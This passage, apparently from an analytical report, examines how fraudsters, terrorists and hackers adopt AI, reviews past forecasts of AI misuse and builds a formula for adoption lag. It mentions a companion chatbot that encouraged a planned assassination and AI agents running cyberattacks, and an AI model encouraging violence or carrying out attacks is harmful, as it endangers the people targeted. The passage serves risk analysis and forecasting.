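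The count depends on what victims noticed. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, while losses to all investment scams exceeded $8 billion. The FBI concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. It may be right, but there would be the same gap if most investment scammers did not use AI. Ransomware shows more clearly how little victims can see, since only 16 of the 3,611 complaints mentioned AI, although a later headline linked AI to 84 percent of attacks.

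The count may also include cases in which the criminals didn't use AI. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" program would probably mention AI in the complaint, even if a person wrote the whole sales pitch.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference arises because AI-related complaints include a larger share of investment scams, which cost victims far more than most other crimes do. These scams make up 19 percent of AI-related complaints but only 7 percent of all complaints. The higher average therefore doesn't show that AI doubles what a fraudster earns.

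| Type of complaint | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $145,000 | $118,500 |
| Everything else | $14,500 | $13,100 |
| All complaints | $39,900 | $20,700 |

The remaining difference could mean that AI makes scams somewhat more effective, or that people who lose more write more detailed complaints. AI might also increase the number of victims without changing what each one loses. The FBI says scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations that each look different, and to make videos in which celebrities or executives appear to recommend an investment.

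Recorded AI fraud is too small to explain most of the recent growth in cybercrime. Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025, to $20.9 billion. Recorded losses from AI fraud were $893 million. Even if all of that was new in 2025 and none of it would have been lost without AI, it would explain only about a fifth of the increase.

Fraudsters adopted AI quickly because much of their work consists of writing and talking, which chatbots do well. They are still limited by the need to find people who will believe them and, as in other cybercrime, to get the money out. Cheap labour may have reduced the appeal of AI, however. According to the FBI, criminal groups in Southeast Asia run much of the cryptocurrency investment fraud and force trafficked people to do the work. A gang that pays its workers almost nothing saves little by replacing them, although a chatbot can still help each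 worker deceive more victims.

### Terrorist propaganda

Terrorist groups always need propaganda, and they had access to the same tools as fraudsters. CSIS reports that Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan has held AI courses for its propagandists since 2023, and that at least one group linked to al-Qaeda has offered workshops on AI imagery. But in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, a September 2025 review of the evidence, the former UN counterterrorism analyst David Wells found that use was still mostly ad hoc and experimental. He saw little sign that the amount of terrorist material had surged, or that AI-made material appealed to its audience more than conventional material did.

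Wells's main example is a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter that followed the Moscow concert hall attack. Another followed an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, in May 2024. Both attracted wide attention, but such bulletins did not become a regular format. Most of Islamic State's AI material came from supporters, not its official accounts, and Wells found only isolated examples from al-Qaeda.

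Far-right extremists made more use of AI, especially for anti-immigration images and videos in Italy, Germany, France and Ireland. But an analysis of British far-right groups and personalities on X, cited by Wells, found AI-generated content in only about 2 percent of their posts between January and May 2025.

This figure counts posts rather than people, so it would be 2 percent if every account posted 50 times a month and included an AI image in one of those posts. Readers also recognise AI-made pictures more easily than AI-written text. The figure shows that AI had not replaced the far right's other ways of making content, but not how many of these people used it.

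Wells tests three explanations for slow adoption by comparing terrorists with organised criminals, who adopted AI faster:

- *Lack of skill or money.* Many AI tools are free and easy to use.
- *Effective countermeasures.* Online platforms fail to stop a great deal of ordinary terrorist propaganda, so they are unlikely to be stopping most of the AI-made kind.
- *Old leaders and rigid hierarchies.* Some long-established criminal organisations have the same problem and use AI anyway.

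The remaining explanations are ideological objections, which criminals mostly lack, and the possibility that AI does little for terrorists. Wells suggests that groups in the countries with the most terrorism may be satisfied with their existing methods. Islamic State had produced polished videos in many languages years before ChatGPT. Propagandists lack an audience that pays attention and agrees, and making more videos doesn't provide one. CSIS points out that most terrorist propaganda fails to persuade anyone.

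The comparison with criminals has a weakness, because fraud victims complain, which makes fraud easier to detect than a terrorist's questions to a chatbot. Wells also wrote ten months before Juelich's study of Boko Haram came out. His conclusion is therefore much better supported for propaganda than for planning.

### What AI contributed to violence

For most individuals planning an attack, the obvious alternative to a chatbot is a search engine. Wells judged that none of the violent cases known by September 2025 involved help that would have been hard to get elsewhere. The details mostly support him, but the cases differ.

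The man behind the Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas in January 2025 was a serving American special forces soldier who had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven other people. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him warnings and information that was already public on the internet. The company had an interest in saying so, but he could probably have learned as much from a search engine, particularly since he had military training.

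In May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. Wells reports that the attacker had used AI to draft his manifesto and to prepare for the attack. A search engine could not have drafted the manifesto, but a teenager can write one without AI, and the text did not make the stabbing any easier. It is unclear how else he used AI to prepare.

Prosecutors reportedly allege in their charge sheet that the main accused in the deadly car bombing in Delhi in November 2025 used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to build a rocket. CSIS describes him as linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch. A search engine would have led him to the same videos, and the charge sheet, as reported, does not separate what he learned from each source. Because the bomb exploded in a car, the rocket research may have been for another plan. The allegations have not yet been tested in court.

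**Boko Haram's use of chatbots from 2023** is the strongest evidence that AI gave attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. A chatbot can work from a rough description of a captured weapon and answer follow-up questions, whereas a search engine is little use to a commander who doesn't know the weapon's name. The commanders could already get answers from the wider jihadist network, so chatbots mainly saved them time. Nobody has measured whether this led to more attacks or deaths.

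Wells also mentions a man arrested in New York in June 2025 for throwing a home-made bomb onto subway tracks. He said he had "used AI" to help make it, which reveals little about what the AI did. Wells adds that at least two of the three cases (Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York) may not count as terrorism.

A chatbot is comparable to a search engine only when it is used to find information. On Christmas Day 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He had come to kill the Queen and had discussed the plan with a companion chatbot, whose replies encouraged him. A search engine would not have done that, though an online friend might have. We can't know whether he would have gone ahead without the chatbot.

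### Early signs of growth, or ordinary use?

Someone more worried than Wells could read these cases as the slow start of an S-curve. The attacks in Las Vegas, Pirkkala and Delhi all happened within eleven months, and Boko Haram started using AI several years before researchers learned of it. On this reading, terrorists are trying out AI as other people did, and the true curve would be steeper because many cases never reach a court or a newspaper.

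Wells also expects the number of cases to rise, but for the less alarming reason that terrorists will use chatbots as the general public does. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, many of them young, and many now ask a chatbot what they would once have typed into a search engine. AI will therefore turn up in more investigations and trials. Wells contrasts this with cryptocurrency, which terrorists adopted more slowly than analysts had expected, partly because the public was slow to adopt it.

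Suppose 200 people a year plan attacks in some region, and the share who use chatbots in daily life rises from 10 to 60 percent. If all the daily users also use a chatbot while planning, the number of AI-linked plots rises sixfold, from 20 to 120, even though the total number of plots and the number that succeed stay the same.

If AI makes plotters more capable, those who use it should fail less often than those who don't, after allowing for differences in age, training and type of weapon. If it only replaces the search engine, the two groups should fail about equally often. There are far too few public cases to test this, and most became public because an attack went ahead, so they leave out nearly all the failures.

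Wells's argument about everyday use better explains Las Vegas and Pirkkala, where AI apparently added little. It fits Boko Haram less well, because the group adopted AI deliberately for its usefulness. Only about 13 percent of people in Chad, one of the countries where the group operates, were online in 2025, and Boko Haram's leaders had to organise training and decide who could have access.

### Comparing the attackers

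A type of attacker may produce its first known AI case late because the group is small, rather than because its members are reluctant. Suppose every attacker has a 0.2 percent chance each month of using AI in a crime and being found out. Ten thousand fraudsters would produce about 20 known cases in the first month. Twenty lone attackers would take 25 months on average to produce their first, which happens to be the time between ChatGPT's release and the Las Vegas bombing. The average lone attacker may therefore be no slower to adopt AI than the average fraudster.

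The lags in the table are rough estimates for the same reason, and because the groups differ in how well they hide.

| Attacker and use of AI | Motive | Skill needed | Physical bottleneck | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery | Sexual gratification, humiliation, extortion | Little | None | Under a year |
| Fraudsters who deceive victims | Money | Little | None | About a year or less |
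| Hackers who use AI agents | Money, espionage | High before ready-made tools, now much lower | None | Months for a state-linked group, about a year for many others |
| Terrorist groups that make propaganda | Political | Little | None | Not over after nearly three years |
| Terrorist groups that plan attacks | Political | Little | Weapons, people, travel | About a year for Boko Haram, unknown for others |
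| Lone attackers who plan attacks | Grievance, ideology, fame | Little | A weapon | Unknown |
| Would-be biological attackers | Mass death | Very high | Materials and laboratory work | No known adoption |

The need for physical work only partly explains which attackers took up AI quickly. It distinguishes image-makers and fraudsters, who don't need it, from biological attackers, for whom the laboratory trial showed that it is a serious difficulty. But terrorist propagandists don't need physical work either, and they took up AI slowly, while Boko Haram adopted AI for planning even though its attacks still require fighters and guns. The need for physical work mostly limits how much harm results from using AI, and has less effect on whether attackers use it.

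Skill explains the hackers' behaviour well, since many of them adopted AI agents when ready-made tools appeared, but it can't explain why propagandists made so little use of free and simple tools. Organisational habit is also a poor explanation, since Boko Haram had been fighting for more than a decade when it set up its AI units, and Wells found that old criminal hierarchies had adopted AI too.

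Concern for the message fits terrorist groups better. An audience sees their propaganda but not their planning, which would explain the contrast between the two. This concern doesn't explain why hackers had to wait.

The explanation that covers the most cases is that attackers adopt AI when its advantage over their present method outweighs the trouble of switching. A deepfake program replaced hours of skilled editing, and a chatbot saved Boko Haram's commanders a long wait for an expert. Islamic State's media teams already had a method that worked, so they had less to gain. Hackers could have benefited from AI before it was packaged into easy-to-use tools, which removed most of the trouble of switching. Terrorists have also adopted other technology when it solved a specific problem. CSIS reports that in 2023 the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members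 into Punjab.

This explanation can become circular if we judge that AI was useful to an attacker because the attacker adopted it. Boko Haram is the best evidence for the explanation, because former members described both the old method and what was wrong with it. Two cases fit it least well. The AI news bulletins of 2024 cost little and won worldwide publicity, so a group that weighed only benefits and trouble should have made more of them. Concern for legitimacy may be needed to explain why they did not become routine. The Las Vegas bomber, by contrast, used AI although it seems to have given him almost nothing, most likely because asking a chatbot had become ordinary.

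## How earlier forecasts of AI misuse turned out

It is easier to explain an adoption lag after it ends than to predict when it will end. Since 2018, researchers and government agencies have published forecasts of AI misuse that include dates, and enough time has passed to check several. A forecast can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so it helps to score separately whether misuse changed in the predicted direction, whether it changed at the predicted time, and whether the attacks and attackers were of the predicted types.

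### Expecting too much too soon

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) was the first broad attempt to forecast how people would misuse AI. The 26 researchers who wrote it came from universities, think tanks and companies such as OpenAI. They considered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, or by early 2023.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, predicted that AI would do work that had required skilled people, so more attackers could carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets. It also predicted new attacks, such as impersonation with synthetic speech. The report included scenarios as illustrations, not definitive forecasts. In one, criminals use AI to keep finding software flaws, infect hundreds of millions of devices and force tens of millions of people to pay a €300 ransom.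 In another, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside recognises a finance minister in Berlin, drives up to her and explodes.

Very little of this had happened by February 2023. Criminals had cloned voices in a few frauds, and in March 2022 somebody released a clumsy fake video of Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender. The automated hacking of 2025 and 2026 fits the prediction much better. The prediction was therefore broadly right, but automated hacking came two or three years later than a reader in 2018 might have expected.

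Whether that counts as a failed forecast depends on the deadline. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the 26, said in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* that they had imagined the next five to ten years. That would extend the deadline to 2028. Strictly, the five years applied to the technology, and Brundage and colleagues didn't separately estimate how long attackers would take to adopt it.

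The physical scenarios have fared worst. As far as the public record shows, no terrorist has killed anyone with an autonomous robot. The closest case in those five years involved a state. According to The New York Times, Israel killed an Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020 with a remote-controlled machine gun aimed with the help of AI.

In predicting which kinds of misuse would occur, Brundage and colleagues erred most on sexual deepfakes, which had begun to spread a few months before their 2018 report. They mentioned these deepfakes briefly, mainly as an early sign that people might stop trusting video, and gave far more attention to robots and ransomware. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 percent were pornography made without the consent of the people shown. Sexual deepfakes were thus the most common form of visual AI abuse.

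Security professionals also expected AI-based attacks too soon. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at Black Hat, a hacking conference, in which 62 percent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. No clear public case of an AI-based cyberattack followed in that time, though some attacks may have gone unnoticed. The evidence available in 2018 that AI could help attackers came from well-intentioned researchers, such as a team at the security firm ZeroFox whose program wrote personalised tweets to tempt people into clicking a link.

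### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts, who ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum warned that AI-made content could disrupt elections, and countries with roughly half the world's population were due to vote that year. Two incidents around that time gave reason for concern. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

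Later counts of AI-made election disinformation were low. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 cases from around the world that the magazine WIRED had collected. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the false election material its fact-checkers identified, though it had an interest in reporting good news about its own platforms.

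These figures count only the fakes that somebody noticed, and they don't measure how many votes those fakes changed. One convincing recording in a close race could matter more than a hundred others. But enough AI fakes to dominate an election would have been hard to miss.

The warnings may have helped prevent the harm. In February 2024, twenty technology companies promised to combat deceptive AI content in elections, and American regulators declared AI voices illegal in unsolicited automated calls. A forecast that prompts people to prevent the harm hasn't failed in the usual sense. But plenty of ordinary falsehoods still got through that year, so prevention probably wasn't the main reason for the low counts.

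A better explanation is that difficulty making fakes was not what limited political misinformation. A false caption on a real video costs nothing and can reach the same audience. The forecasters were right that political deepfakes would become more common, but they overestimated their importance in 2024. They also worried a great deal about foreign governments, but an American political consultant arranged the New Hampshire calls. The tools have improved considerably since then, so the 2024 counts are a weak guide to later elections.

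### Predictions that could hardly fail

In January 2024, Britain's NCSC forecast in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of at least 95 percent. The NCSC added that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would itself indicate that attackers were using AI effectively.

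By that standard, any increase would confirm the forecast, whatever caused it. Suppose attacks had a 90 percent chance of rising over two years without help from AI and a 98 percent chance with it. Seeing a rise would then multiply the odds that AI was contributing by only about 1.09. In its annual review, the NCSC (2024) nevertheless stated that criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, so it was in effect judging its own forecast.

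Some parts of the January 2024 forecast were specific enough to check:

- *Who would gain, and where.* The NCSC expected the largest gains among low-skilled attackers who trick people into giving up passwords or money. It expected little or no gain in lateral movement within a network. Fraudsters did adopt AI quickly, and few of the accounts that Anthropic banned had used Claude for lateral movement.
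- *When advanced uses would appear.* The NCSC thought them unlikely before 2025 and expected well-resourced states to benefit most. The first well-documented case came in late 2025, from a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state.
- *What advanced uses would require.* The NCSC stressed high-quality training data, such as a large collection of malicious software. The state-linked group instead used a commercial model and built software around it.

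The error about training data mattered for later forecasts. Few attackers have a large private collection of malicious software, so most could not have taken part for years if they had needed one. Software that directs an existing model is much easier to share.

The agency's next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), was more accurate. The NCSC predicted that AI would improve existing methods rather than create new ones, that many attackers would repurpose open-source models, and that skilled criminals would turn penetration-testing tools into services for novices. This is close to what the agency described in November 2026, when ARTEX and similar tools were spreading, except that ARTEX was free. The NCSC had also expected automation to help skilled attackers avoid detection, but Martin reports that the new tools were noisy and easy to detect.

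One judgement in the May 2025 forecast is hard to score. The NCSC considered fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", and British analysts use "unlikely" for a probability of roughly 25 to 35 percent. By mid-November 2026, Miessler's database listed 25 attacks that AI had run on its own. Whether any of them was the kind of attack the NCSC considered unlikely depends on what counts as advanced. Even if one was, it would be weak evidence of poor judgement, because events with a 30 percent probability should happen about three times in ten.

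In June 2026, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, predicted that hackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026). The same month, however, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. The rise that began in September is consistent with both statements, but only the alliance's warning indicated how soon organisations needed to prepare.

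The rise in AI-assisted attacks had already begun when the NCSC gave its last warning before the rise became public. On 3 November, Horne spoke of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September. This is compatible with what the experts saw, since the November attacks used old weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones. Tracking exploitation of the new flaws would therefore have missed those attacks.

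### What experts expected of AI and epidemics

Forecasters have also predicted advances much too late, most clearly in AI's knowledge of biology. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59 percent knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two.

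The main question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The participants then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular capability, and for scenarios with added safeguards. The table gives the experts' median estimates. The superforecasters' answers on AI capabilities were similar.

| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
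|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, then tested OpenAI's o3 model with SecureBio and found that it had already matched the virologists by April 2025. Most of the forecasts, made only a few months earlier, were at least five years too late. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second capability from the list, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

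AI passing the test doesn't mean that the risk is now 1.5 percent, because people who thought this would take until the 2030s may have imagined that a model able to do it would be far more capable in other ways too. The test was easier for AI than they thought. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025, beginners with access to models such as o3 were no more likely than those without it to complete the whole sequence of tasks.

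The estimates also seem inconsistent. AI that lets half of all non-experts make a live virus seems much more dangerous than AI that answers questions about experiments, but the median for the virus scenario was 0.25 percentage points lower. With 46 experts, that gap may be due to chance, but the closeness of the two medians still suggests that many of the experts treated success on a written test as almost equivalent to success in a laboratory.

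Events are unlikely to show whether 0.3 or 1.5 percent was closer to the truth. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97 percent at the lower annual rate and 86 percent at the higher one, so ten years without one would barely favour the lower estimate.

### Was "don't panic yet" bad advice?

Hughes and colleagues' advice to industry in spring 2026 looks like the clearest case of a forecast that events overtook, though strictly it was a description with a recommendation. They found that AI was not yet bringing real benefits to the people they studied, and by writing "yet" they allowed for change.

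The description was accurate for forum members when the researchers collected their data, and later data only partly changed it. But it was already becoming outdated when the advice was published, because forum members had started using Claude for coding in January.

The recommendation was broader than the evidence, because companies also face the state hackers and organised gangs that the study left out. By late May the NCSC was telling organisations to expect a surge of urgent software updates as AI found more flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. That prediction soon came true. In November Horne said that developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

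According to the University of Edinburgh summary, the immediate danger to companies was their own poorly secured AI systems, so the advice to stay calm was not advice to relax. Since basic security, such as keeping software up to date, would have stopped most of the autumn's attacks, the advice would mainly have exposed companies that took it as a reason to put off such work.

A more accurate forecast had appeared in February. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) considered the objection that attackers might make little use of AI agents because the agents were unreliable. They replied that low uptake was "an unstable equilibrium". Phishing kits and exploit frameworks had also been unreliable at first, but attackers adopted them because they were cheap enough to use despite frequent failures. At the time, the best AI agents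 solved 12.5 percent of the tasks in one test of attacks on real software flaws.

Hughes and colleagues measured how much forum criminals were gaining from AI, while Zhuo and colleagues asked whether low use would last, so both could be right in February. But Zhuo and colleagues gave no date, so several more years of low use would not have proved them wrong. They were also arguing for building AI that can hack, which gave them a reason to stress the threat.

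*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, May 2026) expected criminal services to package AI agents so that more attackers could run attacks with many steps, but only in 18 to 36 months, or from November 2027 at the earliest. Attackers were using ARTEX by August 2026. Koch was right about the mechanism, but his earliest date was more than a year too late, perhaps because he pictured criminals building a business, which takes much longer than copying a free tool.

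### The scores and the recurring mistakes

| Forecast | Direction | Timing | Type of attack or attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Right | Early for hacking, unless the deadline was 2028 | Right on hacking, little on sexual deepfakes |
| Election warnings, 2024 | Right | Too early | Overrated AI fakes compared with ordinary falsehoods |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Right, but hard to get wrong | About right | Mostly right, wrong about training data |
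| NCSC, May 2025 | Right | About right, one part unresolved | Mostly right |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Right on capability, unknown on epidemics | At least five years late on capability | Unknown |
| Zhuo and colleagues, February 2026 | Right | No date given | Right |
| University of Edinburgh, spring 2026 | Right for forum members, misleading for industry | Out of date within months | Left out the most capable attackers |
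| Koch, May 2026 | Right | More than a year late | Right, though the tool was free |

Forecasters repeatedly treated demonstrations of what AI could do as evidence that attackers were adopting it. A program that writes tempting tweets, or a model that beats virologists on a test, shows only that something is possible. In December 2026 the NCSC warned of a major advance in AI's hacking ability after two models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Those results are strong evidence of capability, but how soon criminals benefit depends on when they can get models that good.

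Some forecasters made the opposite mistake and assumed that low adoption would last. Low adoption can have a cause that disappears quickly, such as the lack of a free tool, so a forecaster who finds it should ask what is causing it and how soon that could change. This is easy to overlook after several false alarms, because each year of low adoption seems to confirm that attackers aren't interested.

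Forecasters also expected exotic uses before dull ones. Experts at a workshop have little reason to discuss fake nudes and better-written scam letters, but these required no new equipment and already had willing users. Brundage and colleagues did give a reason to expect such uses. They predicted that criminals and terrorists would use AI more as society did, because at some point a general-purpose technology becomes easier to use than to avoid.

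Finally, many predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) makes a similarly vague judgement, that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. A bet from 2018 was specific enough to settle without argument. According to IEEE Spectrum, a group of researchers bet cocktails on whether, by the end of that year, a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anyone exposed it. No known video did, so the sceptics won.

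Eight forecasts are too few to measure how often each mistake occurs, and they are not a random sample. Some are famous because they were alarming, and the "don't panic yet" forecast attracts attention because of what happened next. The results are also not independent, since two forecasts come from the same agency and the scores of four depend largely on the events of autumn 2026. The forecasts that predicted events too early date from 2018 to 2024, and those that predicted them too late date from 2025 and 2026. Forecasters may have overcorrected after years of false alarms, or AI may have started to improve faster than they expected. The pattern could also come from the choice of forecasts, so it isn't safe to assume that the next forecast will be too late.

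## How to put the lag into a forecast

Forecasters are less likely to mistake capability for adoption, or to assume that low adoption will last, if they split the attack rate into factors and estimate each one separately:

*successful attacks per year = would-be attackers × share who consider the method × share of those who choose it × share of those who succeed*

The product of all the factors except the last is the number of attempts per year. The formula assumes that everyone who chooses the method tries it once a year. For a crime like ransomware, in which one gang attacks many companies, the formula needs another factor for attempts per attacker. The adoption lag is the time the two middle shares take to rise once attackers can get the technology.

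### What AI does to each factor

AI probably has the smallest effect on the number of would-be attackers, at least for mass violence, because most people who could do great harm don't want to. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. AI may have more effect on the number of people who commit crimes for profit. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that well-paid software jobs keep many capable people out of cybercrime. If AI can replace their skill, people without such job offers could take up cybercrime.

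The effect on the other factors depends on what is holding them down.

| Cause of the lag | Factor it holds down | What AI does to that factor |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Consideration and choice | Raises consideration, but raises choice only where trying AI costs little |
| Lack of skill | Success | Raises it for planning and computer work, mostly leaves it for manual work |
| Concern for the message | Choice | Lowers it where supporters would object to visible AI, otherwise mostly leaves it |
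| Cost | Choice and attempts per attacker | Raises both |
| Lack of ready-made tools | Choice and success | Raises both, sometimes within weeks |

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people a year want to carry out some kind of attack (all the numbers here are invented). If 2 percent of them consider a certain AI-based method, that is 20 people. If 10 percent of those choose it, there are two attempts a year. If 5 percent of attempts succeed, there are 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years.

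If AI doubles the share who consider the method and triples the share who succeed, the result is 1,000 × 4% × 10% × 15% = 0.6 successful attacks a year, six times as many as before. The doubling alone would add 0.1 and the tripling alone would add 0.2, so a forecaster who added both effects to the original 0.1 would expect only 0.4. The effects multiply because the extra people who try the method also benefit from the higher success rate.

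A physical bottleneck can cancel most of this gain. Suppose the attack needs a scarce material that only 6 percent of those who try can get. The success rate then cannot exceed 6 percent, however good the AI's advice is. The result is 1,000 × 4% × 10% × 6% = 0.24, so the bottleneck removes 72 percent of the gain.

This is because the probabilities of required steps also multiply. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates a cyberattack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each required step, assuming the earlier ones worked. In the example, the original 5 percent is a 6 percent chance of getting the material times an 83 percent chance of doing everything else right. Perfect advice on everything else would raise the 83 percent to 100, which would increase the total by only a fifth, to 6 percent.

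A step stops being a bottleneck if attackers can go around it. Anterola and colleagues use a different formula for breaking into a network, because an intruder can either deceive an employee or exploit a software flaw. If deception works 30 percent of the time and exploiting a flaw works 10 percent, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37 percent. If AI raised the success rate for exploiting flaws to 50 percent, the total would rise to 65 percent even if employees became no easier to deceive.

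The factors in the main formula also affect one another. When attackers hear that a method has become more reliable, more of them will choose it. If the share who choose it doubled to 20 percent, the example would give 1.2 attacks a year without the bottleneck and 0.48 with it.

Saving time can have a similar effect, because many people give up. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how long people who want to make a biological weapon would keep trying. Of those willing to spend a month, about 32 percent would spend three months and 8 percent a year. Righetti based these figures on past plots and a survey, then checked them against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships, so they are rough. But if they are about right, AI that cut a year's work to three months would quadruple the share of people who keep going to the end.

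### Why a longer lag only postpones attacks

In the simplest case, a longer lag moves the S-shaped adoption curve later without lowering its ceiling. Suppose the number of attacks per year follows the same curve as in the earlier example of 100 criminal gangs, starting at one and levelling off at 100. The table compares that curve with the same curve shifted three years later.

| Years from now | Attacks per year | Attacks per year with three more years of lag | Reduction |
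|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 4 | 84% |
| 10 | 91 | 56 | 38% |
| 15 | 100 | 98 | 2% |

The right discount for slow adoption depends on the year being forecast. Cutting the forecast by 84 percent would be correct for year five but badly wrong for year 15.

Recent counts predict future attacks poorly while the curve is steep. On the faster curve, there are about 7, 14 and 24 attacks in years three, four and five. A forecast for year six based on the average of those years would be 15 attacks, well short of the curve's 39. Extending the growth rate works better at first but later overestimates the number of attacks. If attacks kept multiplying by 1.75 a year, as they did between years four and five, there would be about 400 in year ten, more than four times the number on the curve.

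Real curves can be much steeper than this one. ARTEX spread so quickly in autumn 2026 that a forecaster who reviewed the data once a year could have missed the whole rise.

### What years without an attack show

For the most severe kinds of attack, there may be no recorded cases to count, but their absence still limits how high the rate could have been. If attacks happen independently at a constant average rate of *λ* per year, the chance of seeing none in four years is *e*^(−4*λ*). This chance is 5 percent when *λ* is about 0.75, and smaller at any higher rate. Four years without an attack therefore give a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.75 attacks a year.

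That bound is high, so four clean years are only mildly reassuring. In the worked example, the chance of four clean years is 67 percent at a rate of 0.1 a year, 38 percent at 0.24, and 9 percent at 0.6. The record is evidence against the highest rate but does little to distinguish between the other two.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate, and that assumption is the most likely to fail when attackers are adopting a new technology. Suppose the rate doubles every year. Rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 would give a 5 percent chance of four years without an event, and the fifth year's rate would be 3.2. The upper bound for next year is then more than four times the constant-rate figure. Terrorism has risen quickly before. Righetti cites figures showing that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

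A record can also show no attacks because nobody wrote down the ones that happened. If investigators recognise only half of attacks, the bound doubles from 0.75 to 1.5. Attempts that fail or that police stop early are even more likely to go unrecorded. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists felt strongly that more than ten people a year there intend to use it.

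### Which forecasts need a discount for the lag

A forecast based on past attacks already includes the adoption lag, because attackers who had not adopted AI are part of the record. Discounting it for slow adoption would count the lag twice. A forecast based on tests of what AI can do needs that discount, because the tests don't reflect the lag. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes a similar distinction for hacking, explaining that tests measure how reliably a model performs a task, while attackers' use of the model also depends on outside factors, such as whether it makes their existing operations much cheaper.

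Many forecasts combine the two kinds of evidence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm from nine types of cyberattack. It takes its starting figures mostly from before attackers used AI widely, then estimates how much harm AI would add if it were "fully used by all threat actors". Only the added harm assumes full adoption, so only that part needs a discount for the lag.

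Suppose there were 100 successful ransomware attacks a year before AI, and tests suggest that gangs using AI would succeed 80 percent more often. If every gang used it, there would be 180 successful attacks. If a quarter of the gangs used it, and they were otherwise typical, there would be 120. Multiplying the whole 180 by a quarter would give 45, fewer than before AI.

A forecaster who starts from last year's recorded total of 120 should not reduce it for slow adoption, because that total already reflects last year's lag. Adding the full 80 would also be wrong, since the resulting 200 attacks would be more than if every gang used AI. The forecast should rise only to account for adoption beyond last year's level. If half the gangs are likely to use AI next year, it should be 140.

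It can be hard to tell whether an expert's estimate includes the lag. An expert who says AI will double the number of attacks may mean by next year, or only once every attacker uses it. Asking which they mean is easy and can change the forecast a great deal.

### How published models treat willingness

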